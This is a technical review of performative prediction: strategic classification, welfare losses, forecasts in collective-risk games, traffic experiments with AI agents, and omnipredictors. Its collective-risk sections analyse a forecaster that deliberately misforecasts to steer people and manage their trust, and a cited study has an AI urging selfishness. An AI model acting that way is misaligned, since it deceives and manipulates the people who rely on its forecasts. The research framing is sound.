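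What the institution discloses can also affect the burden. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of an employer who announces that an interview will test either problem solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Cautious applicants prepare for both. For a fixed hiring rule, announcing more possible rules can only increase the burden, but the employer may then be able to use a less strict rule. In simulations on artificial data, accuracy rose with the number of possible rules, while the burden first fell and then rose moderately. A regulator who wanted the lowest burden would therefore have required partial disclosure.

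### From accuracy to welfare

In all these methods, accuracy remains the main goal. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, argue that welfare should be the objective and accurate prediction a means to it. They define welfare as

E[w(x) u(x, y)],

where u is a person's utility under the model or policy in use and w is the weight a planner gives that person. Accuracy is the special case in which everyone gains 1 from a correct prediction and nothing from a wrong one, and all weights are equal. Someone who trains for accuracy has thus already adopted a view about whose interests count.

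Rosenfeld and Xu give the example of a school that predicts which pupils would pass an exam if they received extra help. A model trained for accuracy does not account for how much each pupil would benefit from passing, and some of the pupils it selects may decline the help. Rosenfeld and Xu propose adding such considerations in stages. The designer first weights correct predictions by their value to each person, then includes the institution's decisions and limits, such as the number of places, and finally includes people's own choices, such as whether to apply.

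Rosenfeld and Xu are right that accuracy is not neutral, but a planner's welfare function is not necessarily better. They acknowledge several standard criticisms of welfare economics, including that it relies on subjective judgements and assumes rational behaviour. To use welfare as a loss, a designer needs to know people's utilities, compare them between people, and choose a rule for adding them up.

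Simply asking people for their utilities does not work, because anyone who wants a better prediction will report the highest value allowed. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) proposes an auction among the people in the training data. Each person bids what a correct prediction is worth to them, and the training algorithm uses the bids as weights. Raising a bid never turns that person's correct prediction into a wrong one. A person whose prediction is correct pays the lowest bid that would have kept it correct, which is usually zero, and a person whose prediction is wrong pays nothing. Under these rules, nobody can gain by misreporting. For common linear models, the expected total payment stays below a fixed limit however large the sample, and people who use the finished model pay nothing.

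Sadi and colleagues measured the trade-off between welfare and accuracy on US census data, using simulated values instead of real bids. When the value of a correct prediction depended on a person's weekly working hours, training for welfare raised welfare by up to 5% with relatively little loss of accuracy. When the value depended on the outcome being predicted, welfare rose by as much as 23%, but accuracy fell by as much as 21%. The amount of accuracy lost therefore depends heavily on who values correct predictions most. The auction suits medical diagnosis better than lending, since applicants who would default may still want the loan.

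Even honest bids are hard to compare between people, because a rich person may bid more than a poor person while caring less about the prediction. Strategic classification usually sets the value of acceptance to 1 for everyone, which raises the same difficulty. If two applicants each spend $200 to get a loan worth $400 to one and $4,000 to the other, their costs are 0.5 and 0.05 on this scale but equal in dollars. A designer who minimises total burden must choose between these scales, and the choice affects whose costs the model reduces first.

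### Three ways to add up costs

Even when people agree on the measurements, the choice of model can depend on the rule for combining them. The table compares four invented models for two groups with equal numbers of qualified people. The first two rules subtract 20 times a burden from the accuracy in percentage points, so 0.05 of burden offsets one point of accuracy. The sum rule uses the average burden, which ranks the models the same way as the total, and the worst-off rule uses the higher of the two groups' burdens. The third rule selects the most accurate model that keeps the burden on each group at or below 0.40.

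| Model | Accuracy | Burden on A | Burden on B | Sum rule | Worst-off rule | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 73.0 | 69.0 | no |
| 2 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.50 | **74.0** | 70.0 | no |
| 3 | 82% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 73.6 | **73.2** | no |
| 4 | 79% | 0.34 | 0.36 | 72.0 | 71.8 | **yes** |

Accuracy alone selects model 1, the sum rule selects model 2, and the worst-off rule selects model 3. Under the sum rule, group A's very low burden in model 2 offsets the high burden on B. The worst-off rule would select model 3 over model 2 even if the two were equally accurate, although model 3 quadruples A's burden and lowers B's by only 0.06. Someone who objects to that trade-off could give group B extra weight in the sum instead of absolute priority.

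The limit gives group B a guarantee that does not depend on how much accuracy is worth, but the choice of model is sensitive to the exact limit. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.45 would change the choice to model 3 and increase accuracy by three points. Both the limit and the worst-off rule use group averages here, so a few people in either group could still face very high costs.

Rosenfeld and Xu list other rules, including one that subtracts a multiple of the variance in utility from average utility. If the multiple is large, this rule can favour making well-off people worse off even when nobody else benefits. Data on applicants can provide the numbers in such a table, but can't determine which rule to apply to them.

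### Measures that assume less

Milli and colleagues prefer social burden to expected utility because it does not depend on how people behave. To calculate expected utility, they would have to assume that applicants know the rule and respond to it optimally, which they consider unlikely in practice. Social burden requires only the minimum cost of changing enough to be accepted, whether or not anyone makes the change.

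As a result, social burden includes costs that nobody incurs. In the lending example, an applicant with a true score of 0.4 would have to spend 1.5 times the value of a loan to reach a threshold of 0.7, and twice its value to reach 0.8. A sensible applicant gives up in both cases and has a utility of zero, yet the burden is higher at the second threshold. Social burden is therefore useful for measuring how hard the rule makes it to get a loan, but misleading as an estimate of what people spend.

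The measure also requires the lender to know who is qualified. The lender has no repayment records for rejected applicants, who include many of those with the highest burden, so it has to estimate the burden partly from another prediction or an experiment.

Costs are hard to observe too, and a wrong estimate can reduce accuracy. In a test on artificial data, Levanon and Rosenfeld trained a model on the assumption that changes cost four times as much as they did. The model was right 74% of the time, compared with almost 100% for a model that used the true costs. Training for the worst case over a wide range of possible costs raised the figure to 91%.

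Burden is less sensitive to this kind of error. If the lender overestimates every cost by the same factor, it overestimates every model's burden by that factor, so the models keep the same ranking. The same error can change their ranking by expected utility, because the scale of the costs determines who applies and who gives up. Even when it uses burden, the lender needs the right scale to predict accuracy. If changes cost half as much in the lending example, the most accurate threshold moves from 0.7 to 0.9.

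This protection fails when the size of the error differs between groups. If a lender assumes equal costs per point when one group's costs are really twice as high, it will underestimate that group's costs by half and may choose the wrong model under any of the three rules. To avoid this, it would need separate estimates of each group's fees, time and lost earnings.

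## What changes when the people predicted depend on one another?

In the lending examples, each applicant's costs and chances of repaying depend on the lender's model but not on what other applicants do. But many predictions are about people who affect each other more directly. For example, a few vaccinated people cannot stop an epidemic, and a road stays fast only if most drivers avoid it.

The cost of gaming a model can depend on what other people do. In *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) discuss a university that treats the number of books in an applicant's home as a sign of promise. Parents can buy books that nobody will read, but if they all do so, books become expensive. Under one of the paper's cost formulas, with made-up numbers, an applicant would raise a feature by 0.6 if nobody else applied, but by only 0.2 with one similar rival.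 A university that ignored the rival's effect would expect three times as much gaming as occurs. Hossain and colleagues prove that if these costs are symmetric between people and suitably convex, there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing only their own choice.

A forecast can have more influence when there are several equilibria, because it can determine which one people end up in. António Góis and colleagues study this case in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, which they present as the first performative model of people who depend on one another. Work on "multi-agent" performative prediction usually concerns several learners instead. In *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026), for instance, the agents are models that retrain on data the other models have changed. Retraining is guaranteed to converge only if the feedback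 among the models is weak enough.

### The collective risk dilemma

In a collective risk dilemma, people can pay to cooperate, and if too few do, everyone risks a loss. In the version Góis and colleagues use, each person starts with an endowment B and belongs to a group of M people, consisting of themselves and their neighbours in a network. The group succeeds if at least a share T of its members cooperate. If it fails, each member loses the endowment with probability r. Cooperating costs cB whether or not the group succeeds.

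| | Group succeeds | Group fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of a defector | B | (1 − r)B |
| Expected payoff of a cooperator | (1 − c)B | (1 − r − c)B |

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cleo have 100 euros each and live behind a weak dyke. If at least two of them pay 30 euros for repairs, the dyke holds. Otherwise there is a 50% chance of a flood that costs each of them 100 euros. Ann's expected payoff depends on how many of the others pay:

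| Others who pay | Ann pays | Ann does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 |
| 2 | 70 | 100 |

Ann gains from paying only if exactly one of the others pays, because otherwise her payment doesn't change whether the dyke holds. She gains (r − c)B, or 20 euros, in that case and loses cB, or 30 euros, in any other. If she is unsure what the others will do, she should pay when the chance that exactly one of them pays is above c/r, which is 60% here.

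The forecaster publishes a prediction for each person, and people use the predictions about their neighbours to decide whether to pay.

### Accurate forecasts of success and failure

Suppose first that all three know each other, an arrangement called a clique, and that they fully believe the forecast.

| Forecast | Who then pays | Correct predictions | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | Nobody | 3 of 3 | 150 |
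| Only Ann pays | Ben and Cleo | 0 of 3 | 240 |
| Ann and Ben pay | Ann and Ben | 3 of 3 | 240 |
| Everybody pays | Nobody | 0 of 3 | 150 |

The forecasts "nobody pays" and "Ann and Ben pay" are both perfectly accurate fixed points, but the second leaves the group 90 euros better off. As with the newspaper's two best fixed points, any positive weight on welfare would break the tie. The forecaster would still have to choose who pays, because naming Ann and Cleo, or Ben and Cleo, is just as accurate and gives the same total. Whoever the forecast leaves out ends up with 100 euros, and the other two end up with 70 each.

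Accuracy and welfare conflict if Ann and Cleo both know Ben but not each other. Ann's group is then Ann and Ben, and two thirds of two rounds up to two, so both must pay for it to succeed. The same holds for Cleo and Ben. Ben's group includes all three people and still needs only two of them to pay. All three groups succeed only if everybody pays, but if Ben saw a forecast of that outcome, he would expect his group to succeed without him and keep his money.

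The forecaster can get everybody to pay by predicting that Ann and Ben will pay and Cleo will not. Ann and Cleo pay because they expect Ben to, and Ben pays because he thinks his money is decisive. The forecast is wrong about Cleo, and it leaves Ben with 70 euros when he could have had 100. The only forecast that is right about all three is that nobody pays.

In some networks no forecast makes every group succeed. Suppose a central person has three contacts, each of whom has one further contact, and T is three quarters. The central person pays only if the forecast lists exactly two of the three contacts as payers. The third is then forecast not to pay, and their further contact, who needs them to pay, stops paying after reading this.

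### Why retraining ends with nobody paying

In the clique, where everyone is connected to everyone else, an accurate forecast of success exists, but a forecaster who retrains for accuracy is unlikely to find it in a large population. Góis and colleagues prove that the number of cooperators settles within two rounds of retraining, and that it settles at zero with probability at least 1 − O(1/N), where N is the size of the population.

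The theorem assumes that people trust the forecast completely, that each prediction is yes or no, that c is below r, and that success requires more than one cooperator. It also assumes that the first forecast is random. The forecaster draws a cooperation rate from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1, and uses that rate as the probability of predicting that each person will cooperate.

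Retraining here means predicting that everyone will do what they did last time. Let m be the number of cooperators needed and k the number in the current forecast. People named as cooperators see k − 1 others who will cooperate, while everyone else sees k. Each person cooperates only on seeing exactly m − 1. There are three cases:

- If k = m, the named cooperators all find themselves decisive and cooperate, and nobody else does. The forecast is right, and retraining leaves it unchanged.
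- If k = m − 1, everyone the forecast named as a defector feels decisive and cooperates, while the named cooperators expect the effort to fall short and give up. The two sides swap, so N − m + 1 people cooperate, and in the next round usually nobody does.
- For any other k, nobody sees m − 1 others, so nobody cooperates.

Once the forecast is that nobody will cooperate, it keeps coming true. With 100 people and 50 cooperators needed, a first forecast of 50 leads to lasting success. A first forecast of 49 leads 51 people to cooperate once and nobody after that. With any of the other 99 possible first forecasts, nobody ever cooperates. If all 101 first forecasts are equally likely, the chance of lasting success is just under 1%.

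The three-person clique is too hopeful an example, because the swap there happens to produce exactly two cooperators, so half of the possible starting numbers lead to success. The chance of success also depends on how the forecaster picks the first forecast. If it tossed a fair coin for each of the 100 people, it would name exactly 50 about 8% of the time, and this chance would shrink only in proportion to 1/√N as the number of people N grows. A forecaster who knew the threshold could start at 50 and be both accurate and useful from the first round. Adding welfare to the loss would not lead retraining to that forecast, because a welfare term, like a penalty on defaults, does not affect retraining.

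Góis and colleagues say this result minimises welfare, which is slightly imprecise. In the dyke example, the total is 150 euros when nobody pays, but only 120 when one person pays in vain. They treat the cost of such wasted payments as negligible.

They also simulated retraining on scale-free networks, in which a few people have many contacts and most have few. In the larger networks, groups spent nearly all their time below the threshold, although these networks cycled between states more often than they settled in one.

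### Trust limits steering

Real people might stop listening to a forecaster who is often wrong. Góis and colleagues therefore let people weigh the forecast against their own expectation, α, the probability they would otherwise give to each neighbour cooperating. Trust, τ, is the probability a person gives to the forecast being the better guide, and it changes after each round by Bayes' rule:

new τ = τL(ŷ) / [τL(ŷ) + (1 − τ)L(α)].

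L(ŷ) is the probability the forecast assigned to what the neighbours did, and L(α) is the probability the person's own expectation assigned to it. Suppose someone with trust τ = 0.5 expects a neighbour to pay with probability 0.8, while the forecast puts that probability at 0.1. If the neighbour does not pay, trust rises to 0.82, and if the neighbour pays, it falls to 0.11. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 that turns out wrong permanently reduces trust to 0.

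People now compute their chance of being decisive as a trust-weighted average of the two views, and cooperate if that average exceeds c/r. This gives a forecaster who cares only about welfare a reason to be accurate some of the time.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo in the chain all start with τ = 0.5 and α = 0.8. On his own, Ben expects a 32% chance of being decisive, well below the 60% he needs. The forecaster can make up the difference by predicting that Cleo will certainly pay and Ann probably won't. Ann and Cleo then both pay, and Ben's trust falls. The table, calculated from Góis and colleagues' formulas, shows what happens when the forecaster gets all three to pay whenever it can.

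| Round | Ben's trust beforehand | Forecast for Ann | Forecast for Cleo | Number who pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 100% | 3 |
| 2 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 | 82% | 34% | 100% | 3 |
| 4 | 71% | 29% | 100% | 3 |
| 5 | 53% | 15% | 100% | 3 |
| 6 | 21% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

By round 2, Ben trusts the forecaster so little that no forecast could raise his estimate above 43%. The forecaster therefore predicts that nobody will pay, and nobody does. Ben had expected his neighbours to pay, so this correct forecast surprises him and his trust rises to 82%. The forecaster has exposed all three to a 50% risk of flooding so that Ben will believe it later.

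Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much weight the forecaster gives to future success. Góis and colleagues show that a pattern of this kind is best if success in the next round counts for 40–50% as much as success now. If it counts for less than 25%, the forecaster repairs trust more gently, through rounds in which Ann and Cleo pay and only Ben's group succeeds. A forecaster optimized only for accuracy would always predict that nobody pays, and trust in it would approach 100%.

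For larger populations, the forecaster needs a gradient. Góis and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision to cooperate with a smooth curve, so that small changes in the forecast have small effects. The gradient of the number of cooperators then adds up, for each person and round, a multiple of

(g₁ − g₂)∇τ + τ∇g₁.

Here g₁ is the person's chance of being decisive according to the forecast, and g₂ is that chance according to their own expectation. Góis and colleagues call the first term "accuracy" because it changes the forecast in ways that affect trust. They call the second term "steering" because it makes people see themselves as decisive. This term is zero when trust is zero. The multiple is largest for people who are close to changing their minds. If the forecast encourages someone less than their own expectation does, g₁ − g₂ is negative, and the forecaster gains by being less accurate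 so that the person ignores the forecast.

Leaving the effect on trust out of training can reduce cooperation. In one test, a forecaster trained without the accuracy term raised cooperation to around 0.4, but cooperation then fell to around 0.1 and did not recover. When training included each forecast's effect on current trust, but not the lasting effect of earlier forecasts, cooperation dropped at first, then recovered but did not rise much higher.

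### The simulated trade-off

The main simulations used scale-free networks of 20 people who played 20 rounds, with c = 0.2, r = 0.4, α = 0.8 and initial trust of 0.5. A neural network predicted each person's next action from everyone's last action. Góis and colleagues trained it to maximize accuracy, the number of successful groups, or both.

When groups needed only 20% or 30% of their members to cooperate, training for accuracy did little harm. At higher thresholds, it led to very little cooperation, which the forecasts predicted almost perfectly. When the model was trained for welfare, more groups succeeded but the forecasts were less accurate. At thresholds just below 100%, few groups succeeded under either objective, probably because no forecast could have made most of them succeed. Results on a grid of 16 people were similar.

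For a threshold of 50%, Góis and colleagues also trained forecasters for both accuracy and group success, and kept each one that no other beat on both measures. These range from accurate forecasters with few successful groups to less accurate ones with more. This estimate of the trade-off is optimistic because it uses the best results from 200 passes of training, each judged on a single game.

A graph neural network bases each prediction on a person's place in the network of people, so it gives the same forecast to two people in identical positions. Success may require one of them to contribute and the other not to, and this type of model failed to promote cooperation when used alone. A test of accuracy could not reveal this failure, because the model could still predict perfectly that everybody would defect.

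### Do people decide this way?

No human subjects took part in this work. During training, the forecaster could calculate exactly how each person would decide and how their trust would change. A real forecaster would have to learn both from experiments.

People also cooperate more than the theorem would suggest. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original laboratory version of the game, in which groups of six people with 40 euros each had ten rounds to collect 120 euros. When failure carried a 90% risk of losing the remaining money, about half the groups reached the target. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) ran a similar game with 1,283 people, mostly in groups of five. Groups that received no messages met the target in an average of 3.75 of five rounds.

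Neither experiment used forecasts, so neither tests the theorem directly, but both cast doubt on the rule that people contribute only when their contribution decides the outcome. Møller and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people contributed more when they expected others to contribute. If that effect is strong, a forecast that everybody will cooperate could come true, and retraining from that forecast could keep cooperation high. A pessimistic forecast could come true for the same reason.

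Møller and colleagues' results suggest that the effects of discouragement may last longer than those of encouragement. An AI assistant that urged people to contribute raised the average to between 4.2 and 4.3 successful rounds, but its effect faded after the first round. An assistant that urged selfishness lowered the average to 2.5, or to 2.0 when it adapted its arguments to the player, and its effect lasted throughout the game.

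The assumption about trust has better support, with conditions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. People therefore need to see outcomes before errors reduce a forecaster's influence. Neighbours who watch each other pay can see them, but someone who reads a forecast of a national epidemic may find that much harder.

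Trust depends on more than past accuracy. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) found that people suspect bias in experts who never change their advice and ignorance in those who revise it, though they complied considerably more with algorithmic advisers. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, repeated false alarms make people less willing to act on warnings, but forecasters can keep their credibility by being open about uncertainty. A welfare-seeking forecaster might therefore need to sacrifice fewer rounds than the model implies if it explained that its numbers were uncertain.

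### Route guidance

Traffic offers a closer test, because experimenters can publish a forecast and watch drivers react to each other. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, used two identical roads. A road's travel time is 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers on it, so if a share p takes one road, the average time is

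60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes.

This has the same form as the squared penalty on a default rate, with a target of one half and a weight already in minutes.

In one experiment, 50 AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini chose between two roads over 60 rounds. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips took 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a warning that many drivers were expected to switch to that road. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, and trips took 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

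When Ezaki and colleagues extended the runs to 100 rounds, the agents kept heeding the warning even though it was wrong day after day. Showing them past messages made little difference. These agents did not discount a failed forecaster, contrary to the trust model's assumption. The effect varied between language models, and the same warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. At its default reasoning setting, the newer GPT-6 Luna crowded one road even without the warning. All the agents had instructions to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the message.

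Human drivers avoided the problem in an experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, which put 240 people in groups of 20. Half the groups got the warning and the other half got the previous day's travel times. Trips averaged about 62 minutes under both, as they would have if everyone had chosen a road at random. Some people regularly took the road that looked faster and others regularly avoided it, so their reactions largely cancelled out. In the theorem about retraining, cooperation collapses because everyone applies the same rule to the same forecast. Populations of similar AI agents may fit that assumption better than people do.

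Sending a message to only some of the agents also kept them from all reacting alike. When 20 agents all saw the previous day's travel times, trips averaged 71 minutes. The average fell to 65 minutes when five of them received the message with the warning instead, but rose to 95 minutes when all 20 did.

The average travel time can be good even when some travelers take much longer than others. In groups of 15 AI agents and five people, the average trip took 71 minutes, but the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. The people were faster because they learned to use the road that the agents avoided. This difference would matter to anyone who had sent an agent to drive for them.

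Traffic researchers have long modelled this kind of feedback. In *Machine-Learned Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (2021), drivers choose routes by predicted travel times, which depend on the traffic those choices create. *Multi-class within-day dynamic traffic equilibrium with strategic travel time information* (2024) accounts for drivers' reactions in its forecasts but doesn't require the forecasts to be perfect.

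In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome as more drivers followed routes recommended by services such as Google Maps and TomTom. At full adoption, drivers together used up to 14% fewer stretches of road than with no guidance. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell at first as adoption rose, but the reductions often shrank as it rose further. In Rome, emissions with Bing Maps were lowest when 20% of drivers used it, and at high adoption they were 9% higher than with no guidance. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption. The simulated recommendations were based on typical traffic and could not adjust to the jams they caused, so live services may do better.

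TomTom's eco-routing, which accounts for fuel use, followed much the same pattern as the other services. A loss that counts each trip's fuel use separately does not include the delay one driver causes others. Coordinating routes can reduce that delay. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a centralised strategy that cut time lost in congestion by up to 30%. To include such effects in a loss, a navigation company would have to predict how many drivers will follow its advice, because the same recommendation can reduce emissions at one level of adoption and increase them at another.

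## Can the choice of loss be left until after training?

Most of the methods so far need the loss to be chosen before training starts. If a school district trains for λ = 1 and its board later prefers λ = 3, the district has to train again, and it may have to try out new models on more pupils. Miller and colleagues' two-stage method avoids this, but it assumes a linear response. Kim and Perdomo also avoid it, without assuming anything about the shape of the response, by limiting what can respond.

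### A separate forecast for each possible prediction

They restrict the setting to outcome performativity, where a prediction can change a person's outcome but not their features, and each outcome depends only on the prediction about that person. Early warning systems roughly fit this description. A flag can change whether a pupil graduates, but not the pupil's marks from last year.

Write p*(x, ŷ) for the probability that y = 1 when a person with features x receives the prediction ŷ. If the district knew p*, it could work out each pupil's expected loss under every possible prediction and choose the lowest, whatever the loss was. Kim and Perdomo therefore train a model p̃ of this function and leave the choice of prediction for later:

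f_ℓ(x) = argmin over ŷ of E[ℓ(x, ŷ, y)], where y = 1 with probability p̃(x, ŷ).

In an invented school like the earlier one, the only predictions are 1 and 0, and pupils with ŷ = 0 get help from a tutor. The table shows the model's graduation probabilities for three pupils and the better decision for each pupil under each of three losses. The brackets give the expected loss of the better decision, then that of the other.

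| Pupil | Graduates with a flag | Graduates without | Forecasting loss, (ŷ − y)² | Steering loss, 1 − y | 1 − y, plus 0.1 per tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | 60% | no flag (0.40, 0.80) | flag (0.20, 0.40) | flag (0.30, 0.40) |
| Eli | 45% | 30% | flag (0.45, 0.70) | flag (0.55, 0.70) | flag (0.65, 0.70) |
| Farah | 97% | 95% | no flag (0.05, 0.97) | flag (0.03, 0.05) | no flag (0.05, 0.13) |

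The district can also mix the first two losses, with weight w on steering and 1 − w on forecasting. Dana's expected loss is then 0.8 − 0.6w with a flag and 0.4 without one, so she gets a tutor if w is above 2/3. This is the same as λ above 2, when λ multiplies the steering loss. Farah gets a tutor only if w is above 0.98, and Eli gets one at any w. None of these changes requires new data or retraining.

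Some changes to the loss don't affect any decisions. If the district doubles the whole loss for pupils from poor families, the figures for both decisions double, so each pupil gets the same decision as before. The weighting matters only if it applies to part of the loss, such as the value of graduating but not the cost of the tutor.

### What an omnipredictor guarantees

The district will never know p* exactly, and p* may be too complicated to learn. Kim and Perdomo ask for something weaker. Take a collection of losses 𝓛, a benchmark class 𝓗 of decision rules, and a tolerance ε. The model p̃ is a performative omnipredictor if, for every loss ℓ in 𝓛,

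PR_ℓ(f_ℓ) ≤ min over h in 𝓗 of PR_ℓ(h) + ε,

where PR_ℓ is the performative risk measured with the loss ℓ. Every rule faces the outcomes that it would itself produce, so this is a guarantee of near-optimality and not just of stability. It is only as strong as the benchmark class, however. If 𝓗 contains only rules that flag pupils with marks below some cutoff, the guarantee is that f_ℓ does about as well as the best cutoff, which may be far from the best possible rule.

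Kim and Perdomo prove that a performative omnipredictor exists for any collection of bounded losses and any benchmark class. The computation it requires grows with the complexity of the losses and the benchmark rules, and with 1/ε², but not with the complexity of p*. They also prove that an algorithm can learn one from suitable data. The collection may include opposed losses, such as 1 − y and y, because p̃ describes only what would happen after each prediction, which doesn't depend on which outcome is considered better.

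The proof uses an idea from ordinary prediction called outcome indistinguishability, which means that a chosen set of tests cannot tell the model's simulated outcomes from real ones. Here the tests compare average losses, and p̃ has to pass two kinds:

- For every loss in 𝓛 and every rule in 𝓗, the average loss that p̃ predicts must be within ε of the rule's real average loss.
- The same must hold for each rule f_ℓ that the district would derive from p̃.

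Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that p̃ predicts a loss of 0.30 for its own rule f_ℓ. By the second test, the real loss of f_ℓ is at most 0.31. Since no rule has a lower predicted loss than f_ℓ, every benchmark rule has a predicted loss of at least 0.30 and, by the first test, a real loss of at least 0.29. The real loss of f_ℓ is therefore at most 0.02, or 2ε, higher than that of the best benchmark rule. The second test is necessary because f_ℓ chooses the prediction with the lowest loss according to p̃, and that loss may be lowest only because p̃ underestimates it.

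### How the algorithm learns the model

A simple regression on past records can fail completely at this task. In Kim and Perdomo's example, there are two equally common kinds of people, x = +1 and x = −1, two possible predictions, ŷ = +1 and ŷ = −1, and

p*(x, ŷ) = ½ + βxŷ.

In the school example, one kind of pupil does better with a tutor, and the other does better without, perhaps because tutoring takes them out of lessons they need. If β is 0.25, a pupil has a 75% chance of graduating if the school makes the right decision about tutoring and a 25% chance if it makes the wrong one. When the school assigns tutors at random, half of the tutored pupils graduate, as do half of the untutored pupils and half of each kind. A logistic regression with one term for the kind of pupil and one for the tutor therefore finds no effect of either and predicts 50% for everyone.

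Kim and Perdomo's algorithm, POI-Boost, does not fix the form of the model in advance:

1. It starts with a probability of ½ for every person and every prediction.
2. It looks for a loss and a rule for which the model's predicted average loss is wrong by at least ε. The rule may come from the benchmark class or from the current model.
3. If it finds one, it adjusts the probabilities for the predictions which that rule makes, so as to narrow the gap, and returns to step 2.
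4. If it finds none, it stops.

In the example, suppose ε = 0.1 and the benchmark class contains two rules, one that always makes the right decision and one that always makes the wrong one. The model at first predicts 50% graduation under the first rule, when the truth is 75%. The algorithm raises its probability for right decisions to 60% and then to 70%, which is within ε of the truth. Two more updates lower the probability for wrong decisions to 30%. The model is still off by five percentage points for both kinds of decision, but it now identifies the best decision for each pupil under the loss 1 − y and under the opposite loss.

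Each update brings the model closer to p* by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end. With losses between 0 and 1 and k possible predictions, it takes at most k/ε² updates, which is 200 here. The search in step 2 is an ordinary supervised learning problem for which software exists, though the search can be very slow in the worst case.

The algorithm has to search separately for each loss, so after training the district can choose only among losses it listed beforehand. If it listed only the forecasting and steering losses, the guarantee does not cover a mixture of the two, because the best rule for the mixture may differ from the best rule for either. The district could instead list 101 mixtures, with w = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Any other w is within 0.005 of a listed value, and switching to the nearest listed value changes a rule's average loss by at most 0.005.

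Kim and Perdomo also give conditions that would cover every bounded loss that depends only on the prediction and the outcome. But the obvious way to check those conditions takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible predictions.

### Random predictions and what they cost

The learning theorem requires data with randomly assigned predictions. Records from an ordinary early warning system, such as Wisconsin's, are not enough, because the system flags pupils by a fixed rule. If it has always flagged pupils with very low marks, the records can't show how those pupils would have done without a flag.

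With random predictions, one data set can evaluate every rule. To estimate the loss of a rule when there are two equally likely predictions, the district keeps the pupils whose random prediction happens to match the rule, adds up their losses, and doubles the total to make up for the half it left out. Kim and Perdomo show that

n ≥ 2k² log(2|𝓗||𝓛|/δ)/ε²

records are enough to estimate the average loss of every benchmark rule, under every listed loss, to within ε with probability 1 − δ. With two predictions and ε and δ both at 0.05, one rule and one loss take about 12,000 pupils. A million rules and a hundred losses take about 71,000, which is only six times as many. Testing the model's own rules takes more data, because those rules change as the model does. The bound for that part grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving ε requires about sixteen times as many pupils.

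The main harm is to pupils who would have benefited from a different prediction. In a trial with 1,000 pupils like Dana, random flags leave about 500 without a tutor, and about 100 of those 500 fail to graduate but would have graduated with one. The district doesn't have to give each prediction the same probability, as long as it knows the probabilities and every pupil could receive every prediction. For example, it could flag a random 90% of high-risk pupils. Each unflagged high-risk pupil would then represent ten in the estimates, which would make the estimates less precise.

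Random assignment may sometimes be unnecessary. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) identifies conditions under which existing records are enough to learn the effect of predictions, if they include the predictions as well as the features and outcomes. Natural inaccuracies in the predictions can help, because similar people may then receive different predictions. Kim and Perdomo leave open how to learn an omnipredictor from such records.

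A district might first run a small trial to test whether its predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning predictions at random and comparing the groups' outcomes with a standard significance test. For graduation rates of 80% and 60%, the paper's formula gives about 40 pupils per group. At that size the average test result only just reaches significance, so the trial would miss the effect about half the time, and 80 per group would be safer. For pupils like Farah, whose rates are 97% and 95%, the formula gives about 740 per group.

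The test compares only average outcomes, so it would detect no effect in Kim and Perdomo's example, where half the pupils graduate under either prediction. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their method therefore cannot rule out an effect.

The researchers could find no data set made for studying this kind of effect, so they used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome, and found an effect in the men's section but not in the women's. The effect was so small that they detected it in only about half of their samples of 100,000. Because a position on a page is not a forecast, the study provides little evidence about how people react to forecasts.

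### Where the restriction fails

Outcome performativity excludes the strategic applicants of earlier sections. A borrower who opens a credit line to look safer has changed x, and p̃ does not describe how x responds to the lender's rule. The guarantee can still cover population changes unrelated to the predictions, such as a new housing estate that brings more pupils of a certain kind into the district. The designer has to specify the possible changes before training, and allowing for larger ones raises the bound on the size of the model. If one kind of pupil could become three times as common, the bound grows ninefold.

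The restriction also excludes cases where people affect one another. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a real school has limited resources, so helping one pupil may leave less help for another. If the number of tutoring places is fixed, the district can raise the charge per tutor until the number of flags matches it. The problem is harder if each tutor takes on more pupils as the number of flags grows. A trial that flags half the school then shows how well tutoring works when half the pupils receive it, but it may work better or worse when only a tenth do. The dyke and the two roads are further outside the theory, because what each person does there depends on the predictions about others.

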